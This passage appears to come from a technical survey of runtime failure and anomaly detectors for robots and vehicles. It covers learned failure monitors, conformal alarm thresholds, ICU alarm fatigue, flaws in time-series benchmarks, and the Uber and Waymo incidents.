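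The researchers tested SAFE on three VLA models in simulation and on a real Franka arm. For the arm, they recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, and kept three tasks out of training. SAFE did best in these real tests too, and took less than a millisecond per step. In several examples, it raised the alarm when the robot missed its grip or an object slipped, which is useful but leaves little time to prevent the mistake.

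The next table gives each detector's average AUROC on simulated tasks that were in the training data and on those that were not. The averages cover the three simulated settings in which every detector worked.

| Detector | Uses failed runs? | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (summed version) | Yes | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Distance from stored features | Yes | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| FAIL-Detect's best score, adapted | Yes | 0.86 | 0.77 |
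| Comparison of successive plans | No | 0.74 | 0.74 |

All three detectors that learned from failed runs did worse on unseen tasks than on seen ones, as the objection to such detectors predicts. Comparing successive plans worked almost as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones, but SAFE still did better. In two of the three settings, though, a method that only measured disagreement among the policy's own plans slightly outperformed SAFE on unseen tasks.

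This is only a partial test of the objection. *SAFE* adapted FAIL-Detect's score by fitting it to failed runs as well, so the table does not show how the original, trained only on successes, would have performed. More importantly, a new task can still produce a familiar kind of failure. A robot that has learned to put a cup on a plate may fail at a new task with a bowl and a drawer because it misses its grip. The test does not show how the detectors would respond to a new kind of failure, such as a cable snagging the arm for the first time.

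### Testing a failure detector in changed scenes

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, trained SAFE on ordinary runs and then tested it on runs with added clutter, new objects, different lighting or reworded instructions. They also tried recording extra runs with deliberate changes, such as a soft toy on the table or a paraphrased command, and using them both to train SAFE and to set its threshold. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are VLA models.

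| Test | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On the real robot, SAFE did worse than a rule that flagged every run. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because always predicting failure gets a high F1 when most runs fail, and the average includes threshold settings that nobody would choose. Even so, a designer could not have relied on SAFE in these scenes. The extra runs helped in all four tests, but with π0 on the real robot, SAFE still did worse than that rule.

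The real-robot training sets were small, with only 44 ordinary runs and 32 altered ones for π0. Training in simulation and using real altered runs only to set the threshold worked better than training on the small real set, which suggests that a shortage of data partly explains the poor result. Rajaprakash and colleagues accept that their detector may still fail on changes unlike those they recorded. Their remedy extends the list of known problems, so Marron and colleagues' argument that no such list is ever complete still applies.

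The objection therefore holds for detectors trained on failures, but avoiding failure data does not solve the problem. In changed scenes, detectors trained only on successes tended to make the opposite mistake, flagging harmless changes as failures. Neither a green towel nor a snagged cable appears in the successful runs, so a detector cannot learn from them which one matters. Measuring the policy's uncertainty helps, but it misses cases where the policy is confidently wrong.

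### Asking a language model whether an anomaly matters

A language model may have learned from its training text that a green towel is harmless and a snagged cable is not, even if the robot has encountered neither. But large language models are slow, and running one on every camera image would take a lot of computation. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) divides the work between two stages.

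In the first stage, a fast detector uses a language model to turn the current observation into a list of numbers, then compares that list with stored lists from ordinary operation. If it is too far from all of them, then in the second stage a larger language model reasons about whether the anomaly endangers the task and decides whether to continue and, if not, which fallback to use. The fast detector identified anomalies more accurately than GPT models that reasoned in words, even when it used a fairly small language model.

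The vehicle keeps moving while the larger model computes its answer. At 2 m/s, it covers 6 m during a three-second wait and may pass the last point where it could have stopped or turned off. The planner therefore restricts the vehicle's movements as soon as the first stage detects an anomaly, so that every fallback remains possible until the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this approach with drones and self-driving cars.

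This design addresses the billboard problem. In the earlier illustration, a novelty detector flagged 60,000 harmless billboards for each real obstacle. If the language model correctly dismissed 99 percent of them, 600 would remain. That is still a lot, but each would cause only a brief restriction and a false fallback, and an unfiltered detector would cause 60,000 false fallbacks. However, the language model can also dismiss a real obstacle. If it did so one time in ten, the car would ignore a tenth of the dangers that its first stage had correctly detected. The system would also miss any danger that the fast detector classifies as normal, because the language model never reviews those events.

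Sentinel, a monitor described in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), avoids that limit by running two parts in parallel. One part compares successive plans to catch erratic movement. The other is a vision-language model that uses camera images and a description of the task to check whether the robot is making progress. It can catch a robot that has stalled or drifted off course even when its plans remain consistent.

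Sentinel needs only successful runs and a task description, and the thesis reports that it detected over 97 percent of unknown failures in simulated and real tasks. That figure does not include false alarms. Two other teams tested the plan-comparison part without the vision-language model and had less success. Xu and colleagues found that it usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished, and in Römer and colleagues' tests its balanced accuracy averaged 68 percent. These results don't contradict the 97 percent, but they suggest that much of Sentinel's performance depends on the vision-language model. Römer and colleagues also object that vision-language monitors detect errors only once they are visible, which is probably too late to save a glass that a robot has dropped.

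## Setting the alarm threshold and testing detectors

Sentinel's 97 percent detection rate is hard to judge without its false-alarm rate, as with any detector of rare events. A machine takes thousands or millions of normal readings for each one it should report, so even a detector that is almost always right about normal readings can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### Rare events and the share of true alarms

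A vehicle that takes 10 readings a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent gives 360 false alarms an hour. Suppose a real event occurs once every 100 hours and the detector catches 99 percent of events. The share of alarms that are true is

detected events ÷ (detected events + false alarms).

| False-alarm rate per reading | False alarms per hour | False alarms per real event | Share of alarms that are true |
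|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 36,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 36 | 2.7% |
| 0.0001% | 0.036 | 3.6 | 22% |
| 0.00001% | 0.0036 | 0.36 | 73% |

Catching every event instead of 99 percent of them would hardly change the last column. For rare events, the false-alarm rate matters much more.

These figures count each reading as a separate alarm. Consecutive readings resemble each other, so one odd billboard might trigger alarms on 30 readings in a row, which an operator would experience as a single alarm. Designers should count separate alarms per hour as well as the share of readings that raise an alarm. They also need long tests, because to be 95 percent confident that a vehicle raises less than one false alarm per 100 hours, a team would have to run it for about 300 hours without a false alarm.

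Whether an alarm that is true 2.7 percent of the time is worth having depends on whether a machine or a person responds to it. With the costs used earlier for the delivery vehicle, stopping was the better choice whenever the probability of danger exceeded 1 percent, so the vehicle should stop at every such alarm. But a person who has gone to check 36 false alarms may not check the next one.

### Conformal p-values

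Many scores have no natural scale. A reconstruction error of 4.5 means little until one knows how often normal readings produce an error that large. A conformal p-value answers this by comparing the new score with the scores of *n* normal readings that the designer kept out of training, called calibration scores:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (*n* + 1).

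With 999 calibration scores, four of which are at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005. If the new reading is normal and comes from the same conditions as the calibration readings, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The chance that it ranks among the top five is therefore at most 0.5 percent. An alarm at *p* ≤ 0.005 has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5 percent, whatever the formula for the score and however bad the model behind it. (A bad model costs detections instead.)

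With 999 calibration scores, *p* cannot go below 1 ÷ 1,000, even for a reading more extreme than anything in the calibration set. An alarm threshold at that level still allows 36 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one per 100 hours, the designer would need about 3.6 million calibration scores, which is 100 hours of recording.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a designer has just one. If the alarm goes off whenever a score exceeds all 999 calibration scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 0.3 percent is 0.997⁹⁹⁹, or about 5 percent. About one designer in twenty would get more than 108 false alarms an hour instead of the expected 36.

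A bigger problem is the assumption that the new reading and the calibration readings are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. At 10 readings a second, 999 readings cover about 100 seconds, perhaps on one stretch of floor in one kind of light. They contain much less information than 999 readings from different days. Conditions also change over time. If dust on the lens increases all the scores until 1 percent of normal readings exceed the old maximum, the vehicle raises 360 false alarms an hour, and there is no way to tell from the formula that the guarantee no longer holds.

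### Accumulating evidence over time

Sequential methods combine p-values from successive readings. Vovk and colleagues proposed one in 2003 that works like a series of bets against the claim that everything is normal. The software starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each reading by a factor such as 1 ÷ (2√*p*). A *p* of 0.001 multiplies the capital by 15.8, and a *p* of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The factor averages at most 1 while the readings are exchangeable, so the chance that the capital reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the machine runs.

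In practice the capital shrinks to almost nothing during hours of normal operation and then takes too long to recover when an event begins. The software can prevent this by resetting the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1, much as CUSUM does with its running total. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo showed in *E-detectors* (2022) that a limit of *L* then guarantees an average of at least *L* readings between false alarms. For one false alarm per 100 hours, *L* is 3.6 million. If the software adds each reading to the calibration set after scoring it, eight equally extreme readings in a row, or 0.8 seconds of data, are enough to pass that limit, even if the set starts with only 999 scores.

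However, eight readings of one harmless billboard would pass it too. The guarantee still requires exchangeable readings, and consecutive camera images are not exchangeable. The designer can take one reading per scene instead of ten per second, which makes the assumption more reasonable but delays the alarm. Delay can also be dangerous. Uber's test car, for example, waited a second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Another problem is that readings from a lasting event gradually enter the calibration set, so the event begins to look normal.

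Other methods deal with drift. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold after each outcome. Applied to alarms, its rule would make the detector a little less sensitive after every false alarm and slightly more sensitive otherwise. This holds the long-run rate near its target however conditions change, but someone has to label which alarms were false. If the software treats every alarm as false, a lasting event will silence the detector. *WATCH* (Prinster and colleagues, 2025) reweights the calibration scores to match current conditions, so it can adapt to mild changes in the input and still signal severe ones. None of these methods can determine from the scores alone whether a gradual change comes from dust or the start of a fault.

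### Alarm fatigue in a hospital

Intensive care shows what happens when people receive hundreds of alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

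Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems, using all the recorded signals and medical records, and judged 88.8 percent of the alarms false. Pairs of them agreed on 95 percent of a sample of 300 alarms.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 86.8% |
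| Pause in heartbeat | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 96.7% |

One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, or 45 percent, so the overall rate is a poor guide to a typical patient's. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal on six of the seven electrocardiogram channels (leads) but an adequate one on the chest lead. Drew and colleagues think that software using every lead would have avoided the problem.

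A majority vote among leads would not always work. In another patient, six of the seven leads seemed to show a dangerous rhythm and one showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues suspect that the patient was brushing their teeth. All six leads depend on the right-arm electrode, so they shared a cause of error, like the frozen vanes on the A321.

True alarms can also be irrelevant. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device quickly ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, all of them life-threatening. Practice guidelines advise against drug treatment for shorter episodes. Another patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six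 days. The sensor and software were accurate, but nearly all of those alarms repeated something the staff already knew.

These results cover one hospital and one make of monitor, and they exclude events that the monitors missed. Drew and colleagues did not measure how quickly nurses responded, but they mention a death, reported in 2010, after which nobody on the ward could recall hearing the patient's repeated low-heart-rate alarms. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, review 13 later articles. In one of them, 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. The review included studies regardless of quality, and self-reports cannot show how many real events nurses missed. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established how strong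 the link is between the number of alarms and fatigue, or agreed on how to measure fatigue. It is widely accepted and very plausible that more alarms cause more fatigue, but designers have no established figure for how many alarms per hour are too many.

### What a report to a person should contain

The same study suggests that monitors should display any signal that indicates an alarm is false. Of 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, eight were recognisable as false from a single clean lead. But the bedside screen displayed only two of the seven leads, often not including the clean one, so a nurse had to print all seven to see it.

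Suppose the delivery vehicle stops at the glass door and calls an operator. "Anomaly score 36" would be a poor report. A useful one would contain:

- the disagreement itself, with the readings on both sides: the ultrasonic sensor measures 3.0 m, while the lidar and the camera measure 20 m;
- recent history, such as the ultrasonic readings falling from 3.2 to 3.0 m as the vehicle advanced, which a jammed sensor would not produce;
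- the camera image, taken before any filter or encoder has removed something from it;
- what the vehicle has already done, and how long it can safely wait;
- how often alarms of this kind have turned out to be real.

The report should also not name a cause unless the software knows it. Reporting "Ultrasonic sensor fault" would encourage the operator to override the only sensor that detected the door. If an alarm repeats, the software should keep one report open and update it when the situation changes. For the patient with the irregular heartbeat, the software needed to report when the condition began, if it ended and perhaps if it got worse.

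Operators also need to know how to respond to an alert. Hogde and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, developers define a strategy that covers the immediate action for an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause. If nobody can name an action for some type of alert, that is a good reason to log it without notifying operators.

### What AUROC hides

Researchers usually compare detectors with measures that do not depend on a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal readings flagged. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the area under it, called the AUROC, is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal reading. Another common measure, FPR95, is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of anomalies.

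Three imaginary detectors all have an AUROC of 0.998 but make different errors. Detector A gives normal readings scores around 0 and anomalies scores around 4, both with Gaussian scatter of standard deviation 1. Detector B ranks 0.2 percent of anomalies below every normal reading and the rest above. Detector C ranks 0.2 percent of normal readings above every anomaly and the rest below.

| Detector | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | The same, per hour | Anomalies caught at 0.36 false alarms per hour |
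|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93% | About 330 | 40% |
| B | 0% | 0 | 99.8% |
| C | 0.2% | 72 | 0% |

B is excellent and C is useless for rare events. The AUROC cannot separate them because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates of 20 or 50 percent that no operator would accept. FPR95 does separate them here, but it is still a share of readings, so even a rate of 1 percent means 360 false alarms in 36,000 readings.

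Papers on image classifiers often define FPR95 the other way round. They choose the threshold that accepts 95 percent of *familiar* images and report the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. In this kind of test, Li and colleagues found that confidence scores missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images. The threshold also rejects 5 percent of familiar images, which would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour. Confidence scores would therefore miss most unfamiliar images even at a threshold with too many false alarms for any vehicle to use.

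Precision depends on how rare anomalies are, so precision measured in a test applies to a working machine only if anomalies are equally rare in both. In popular test datasets, anomalies are far more common than on working machines.

### Flaws in time-series benchmarks

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found four kinds of flaw in the public datasets that most papers used. These datasets came from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a research group whose collection Wu and Keogh call OMNI.

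Many of the benchmark problems are trivial, which Wu and Keogh define as solvable with one line of basic code, such as a line that flags any jump larger than a set size. One-line solutions worked on 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86.1 percent. This shows that the anomalies are obvious, but Wu and Keogh used the labels to choose the best numbers for each series, so the lines are not working detectors. Hundman's system caught 80 percent of the anomalies in the NASA data, which is less impressive than it looks because in about half of those series the anomaly differs from normal readings by orders of magnitude.

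Anomalies are also too frequent in some benchmarks. In three NASA series, one continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data. Such a high share of anomalies inflates precision and makes scores hard to interpret. Wu and Keogh imagine a pump that weakens over ten nights and spoils a batch each night. Flagging only the first night would save ten batches and flagging only the last would save one, but either detector would be credited with finding one anomaly out of ten.

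Some labels in test datasets are wrong. In one channel from the Curiosity rover, the signal freezes three times in nearly identical ways, but only one freeze is labelled an anomaly. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserve a label, such as Independence Day and street protests. A detector that found those seven and none of the labelled five would score zero, even though it had found real anomalies.

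Finally, many recordings stop soon after something breaks, so the anomaly tends to come near the end. A program that always flags the last reading has a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh conclude that researchers should abandon these datasets and that much of the apparent progress may be an illusion. The evidence for the flaws is strong, because anyone can plot the data and check. The flaws mean these tests cannot show whether the newer methods are good, though Wu and Keogh acknowledge that this does not make the methods bad. In their one direct comparison, Hundman's method and a much older one, which looks for the stretch least like any other, both found the single abnormal beat in a minute of heart signal. After Wu and Keogh added noise, only the older method still found it. One example proves little, but few papers test detectors with added noise, and a machine with real sensors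 has to find events in noise.

### How point adjustment rewards guessing

A scoring rule called point adjustment made matters worse. If a detector flags any reading inside an anomaly, the rule counts every reading in that anomaly as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives a sensible reason for the rule, which is that one alert during an event may be enough for somebody to respond in time.

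If a detector flags 2 percent of readings at random, and 100 consecutive readings out of 1,000 are anomalous, it will flag about 18 normal readings and 2 anomalous ones. Precision is 2 ÷ 20 = 10 percent, recall is 2 ÷ 100 = 2 percent, and F1 is 0.03. Point adjustment counts all 100 anomalous readings as detected if at least one is flagged, which raises precision to 100 ÷ 118 = 85 percent, recall to 100 percent and F1 to 0.92. The detector has an 87 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 100 anomalous readings, and that chance increases with the length of the anomaly.

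Kim and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) that point adjustment raised the F1 of random scores from 0.216 to 0.969 on recordings from a water treatment plant, as high as the best published detectors scored. Papers that report only adjusted scores on data with long anomalies therefore give almost no evidence that their methods work.

Kim and colleagues proposed a repair called PA%K, which counts every reading in an anomaly as detected only if the detector flagged at least K percent of them. With K at 20, the random detector's F1 stays at 0.03. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version of point adjustment that requires a flag within the first few readings of the anomaly. It recommends a composite score that counts recall by events, so one warning per event is enough, and precision by readings. The random detector scores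 0.18 on this composite. A designer who cares about operators could also count both recall and precision by events. The random detector would then have one true alarm and up to 18 false ones in 100 seconds, which would show that it is a poor detector.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tests whether random guessing can still score well on the newer measures. It measures how often, across 250 series, a random detector reaches 90 percent of the best score among six real detectors. It also varies how many random attempts the guesser can make before reporting the best one.

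| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly, and a single random attempt typically scores 0.68 on it. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR also allow for slightly misplaced alarms. They extend the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, respectively. With one short anomaly per series, a random detector's AUROC varies widely around 0.5, so enough random attempts will produce a high score. Its precision stays close to the share of readings that are anomalous, which was typically 0.34 percent, so repeated attempts raise it little.

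Lyu recommends measures based on precision and recall, and the explanation is convincing. But repeated attempts are probably less of a danger than the last column suggests. Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series, whereas if a researcher picked one random seed for a whole benchmark, most of the luck would average out. On one of the older benchmarks, guessing could also inflate a precision-based measure after many attempts.

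### Corrected benchmarks

Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, whose 250 series Lyu used. Each series has exactly one anomaly, which the detector must locate. Some anomalies are natural and confirmed by a separate recording. For one series, Wu and Keogh found an abnormal beat in a heart signal, then included only the pulse signal from the same moment, which was subtler. Other anomalies are artificial but plausible, such as a single left-foot step inserted into a record of a limping person's right foot. Nine out of ten volunteers could find that step by eye.

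The archive cleanly tests whether a detector can find an anomaly that is known to exist. It does not test for false alarms on data without anomalies, which Wu and Keogh leave to a separate evaluation. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) points out that every series comes from a single sensor, so the archive cannot test whether a detector finds broken relations between sensors.

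TSB-AD, which Liu and Paparrizos released in 2024, is broader. They removed series with doubtful labels from 40 existing datasets, kept 1,070 series and ran 40 detectors on them, with VUS-PR as the main measure. Simple methods did well. On single-sensor series, the best method was a version of PCA applied to short windows of readings, which scored about 0.42 out of 1. On series with several sensors, the leading methods, including PCA, scored only about 0.31. IBM reported that TSPulse, a small pretrained model from 2025, scored about 20 percent higher than the earlier leaders. Even if this improvement holds up, scores are still near the middle of the scale.

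The European Space Agency's benchmark comes closest to the conditions of a working machine, with real telemetry from many channels, labelled by spacecraft engineers. Its main score counts events and gives precision more weight than recall, because operators have to investigate every alarm. Nguyen and colleagues' best network had a precision of 0.83, so about one in six of its alarms was false, which operators could probably tolerate. It also missed more than a third of the events (a recall of 0.63), even though it was trained on labelled anomalies.

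Researchers have not settled on one measure of detector performance. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds that detectors tend to do well on some measures and not on others, which makes studies hard to compare. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) suggests regularly rerunning the comparisons with random detectors included. Any paper could add random detectors as a baseline with almost no extra work.

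### Comparing runtime monitors on landing images

All these measures ask whether a detector finds anomalies. For a machine that acts on a model's output, it matters more whether the detector prevents mistakes, and the vision-based landing study by Dario and colleagues measures that. It classifies monitors by what they examine. Besides the ODD monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude, it tests two others:

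- An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data and never consults the model. Theirs measures each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejects it if any of the four is extreme for the training set.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor examines the model's internal values or output for signs of error. Theirs records the ranges of values behind correct runway detections and rejects detections outside them.

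Under this scheme, a detector that measures distance in a classifier's features is an OMS monitor, although most papers call it an OOD detector. The stricter usage helps in practice because when an alarm comes from the model's own features, an engineer cannot tell whether the image was unusual or the model misread an ordinary one.

The ODD monitor runs first, then the OOD monitor, then the OMS monitor. Three metrics describe the result, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor rejected it. Residual hazard is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor accepted it. Availability cost is the share on which the model was right and the monitor rejected it. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training.

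| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Of the three monitors tested by Dario and colleagues, only the OMS monitor was clearly selective. The model was wrong on 20.2 percent of all images and on 38 percent of those the OMS monitor rejected. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5 percent of images, and the model was wrong on 22 percent of those, so rejecting images at random would have worked almost as well. The OOD monitor did no better, with errors on 21 percent of the images it rejected. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together stop about half of the errors, and they take the fact that the gains nearly add up as a sign that the monitors complement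 each other. This is weak evidence, because gains from random rejection would also nearly add up.

This slightly underrates the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within the conditions for which engineers have evidence. The monitor may be right to reject an image outside those conditions even if the model finds the runway.

The picture changed when Dario and colleagues altered the images. The table gives a selection of their results.

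| Alteration | Model wrong | Errors stopped by OOD monitor | Its availability cost | Errors stopped by OMS monitor | Its availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 31.9% | All | 67.9% | 12% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | All | 18.4% | 6% | 8.5% |
| Thick fog | 29.3% | 96% | 66.6% | 27% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% | 13.4% | 16% | 10.8% |

The OOD monitor stopped every error on noisy images because it rejected practically all of them, including the two thirds of slightly noisy images that the model handled correctly. The OMS monitor kept most of the correct answers but missed nearly all the errors under heavy noise, probably because the noise disturbed the internal values it relies on. Neither monitor could distinguish harmful noise from harmless noise. Both also failed to detect medium frosted blur most of the time, although it raised the error rate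 to nearly 39 percent, apparently because it changes the four image properties and the model's final values very little.

Dario and colleagues accept the OOD monitor's high rejection rate because OOD conditions are rare. That is reasonable for a camera fault, but less so for fog, which may last a whole approach and is when a pilot would most want help. They also concede that availability is too low for safety-critical use. If flights resembled the unaltered test images and the camera took ten images a second, even the OMS monitor would reject about 40 good images a minute. Rejecting one image does little harm when another follows a tenth of a second later, but the study scored each image separately, so we can't tell from it how often a pilot would lose the runway for long enough to matter.

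## What deployed vehicles did when they met the unexpected

No aircraft acted on the images in Dario and colleagues' landing study, but vehicles on public roads have to act on what they sense. Four American cases show what can go wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The other three involve Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company: a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, and repeated failures to wait for stopped school buses.

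In all four cases, the sensors seem to have detected what mattered, and the failure came later.

| Case | Did the sensors detect it? | Did the software recognise it? | Could a person help in time? | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, Tempe | Yes | No | No, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | Began to slow gently |
| Dark traffic lights, San Francisco | Yes | Yes | Not always, because replies were late | Some cars waited in the street |
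| Flood, San Antonio | Yes | Yes, as possibly too deep | Not reported | Slowed and drove in |
| School buses | Apparently | Apparently, at first | In one reported incident, but the person's answer was wrong | Slowed or stopped, then passed |

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

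The system recorded no sensor faults, and it first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
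| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only after labelling her a pedestrian for long enough to measure her movement, and it never gave her that label.

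At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 6 metres between the first detection and when the software recognised an emergency. That is far more than a lidar's measurement error, so the readings contained her movement, but the software discarded this information each time it relabelled her. A runtime monitor could have treated the repeated relabelling of one object as an anomaly, much as some robot monitors compare successive plans.

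People had foreseen this kind of event. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings. The pedestrian was unexpected only in Marron and colleagues' sense, because the software could not connect her with a concept that would have explained her movement.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it withheld braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

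Once the delay ended, a second rule allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision within the system's braking limits. Otherwise the system would sound an alert and slow the car gently, which it started to do 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay began after 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed, so it did not cause the late recognition. Without the delay, the second rule would still have prevented hard braking, because the car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. The car would still have slowed gently, but the operator would have heard the alert a second earlier, at about the time she looked up from her phone.

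Together, however, the delay and the second rule probably made a large difference. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands. In Volvo's simulations, this system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's path, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and it cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was assessing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

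The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a video, and would have had two to four seconds to respond if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had begun to use one operator per car instead of two. The NTSB adds that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, especially when it rarely fails. A designer who relies on an operator to compensate for a braking delay therefore needs to show that the operator will still be paying attention after hours of uneventful driving.

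The NTSB accepted that briefly withholding an action may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it criticised the rule against braking hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber later removed both rules and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence that the cars could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

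### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Unlike the Tempe software, which never identified what it had encountered, Waymo's cars recognised dark traffic lights, and their designers had planned a response. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may occasionally request a confirmation check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed replies, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

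Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car, because it takes a few seconds and may prevent a collision. Waymo says the procedure had also worked in smaller power cuts. It failed when many cars needed help at once. If requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue keeps growing. Waymo published neither the number of requests nor the number of staff, so the numbers in this example are invented. If ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 20 a minute. A car hardly waits when five requests arrive a minute, but at 30 a minute the queue grows by ten every minute. After 12 minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait six minutes for a reply.

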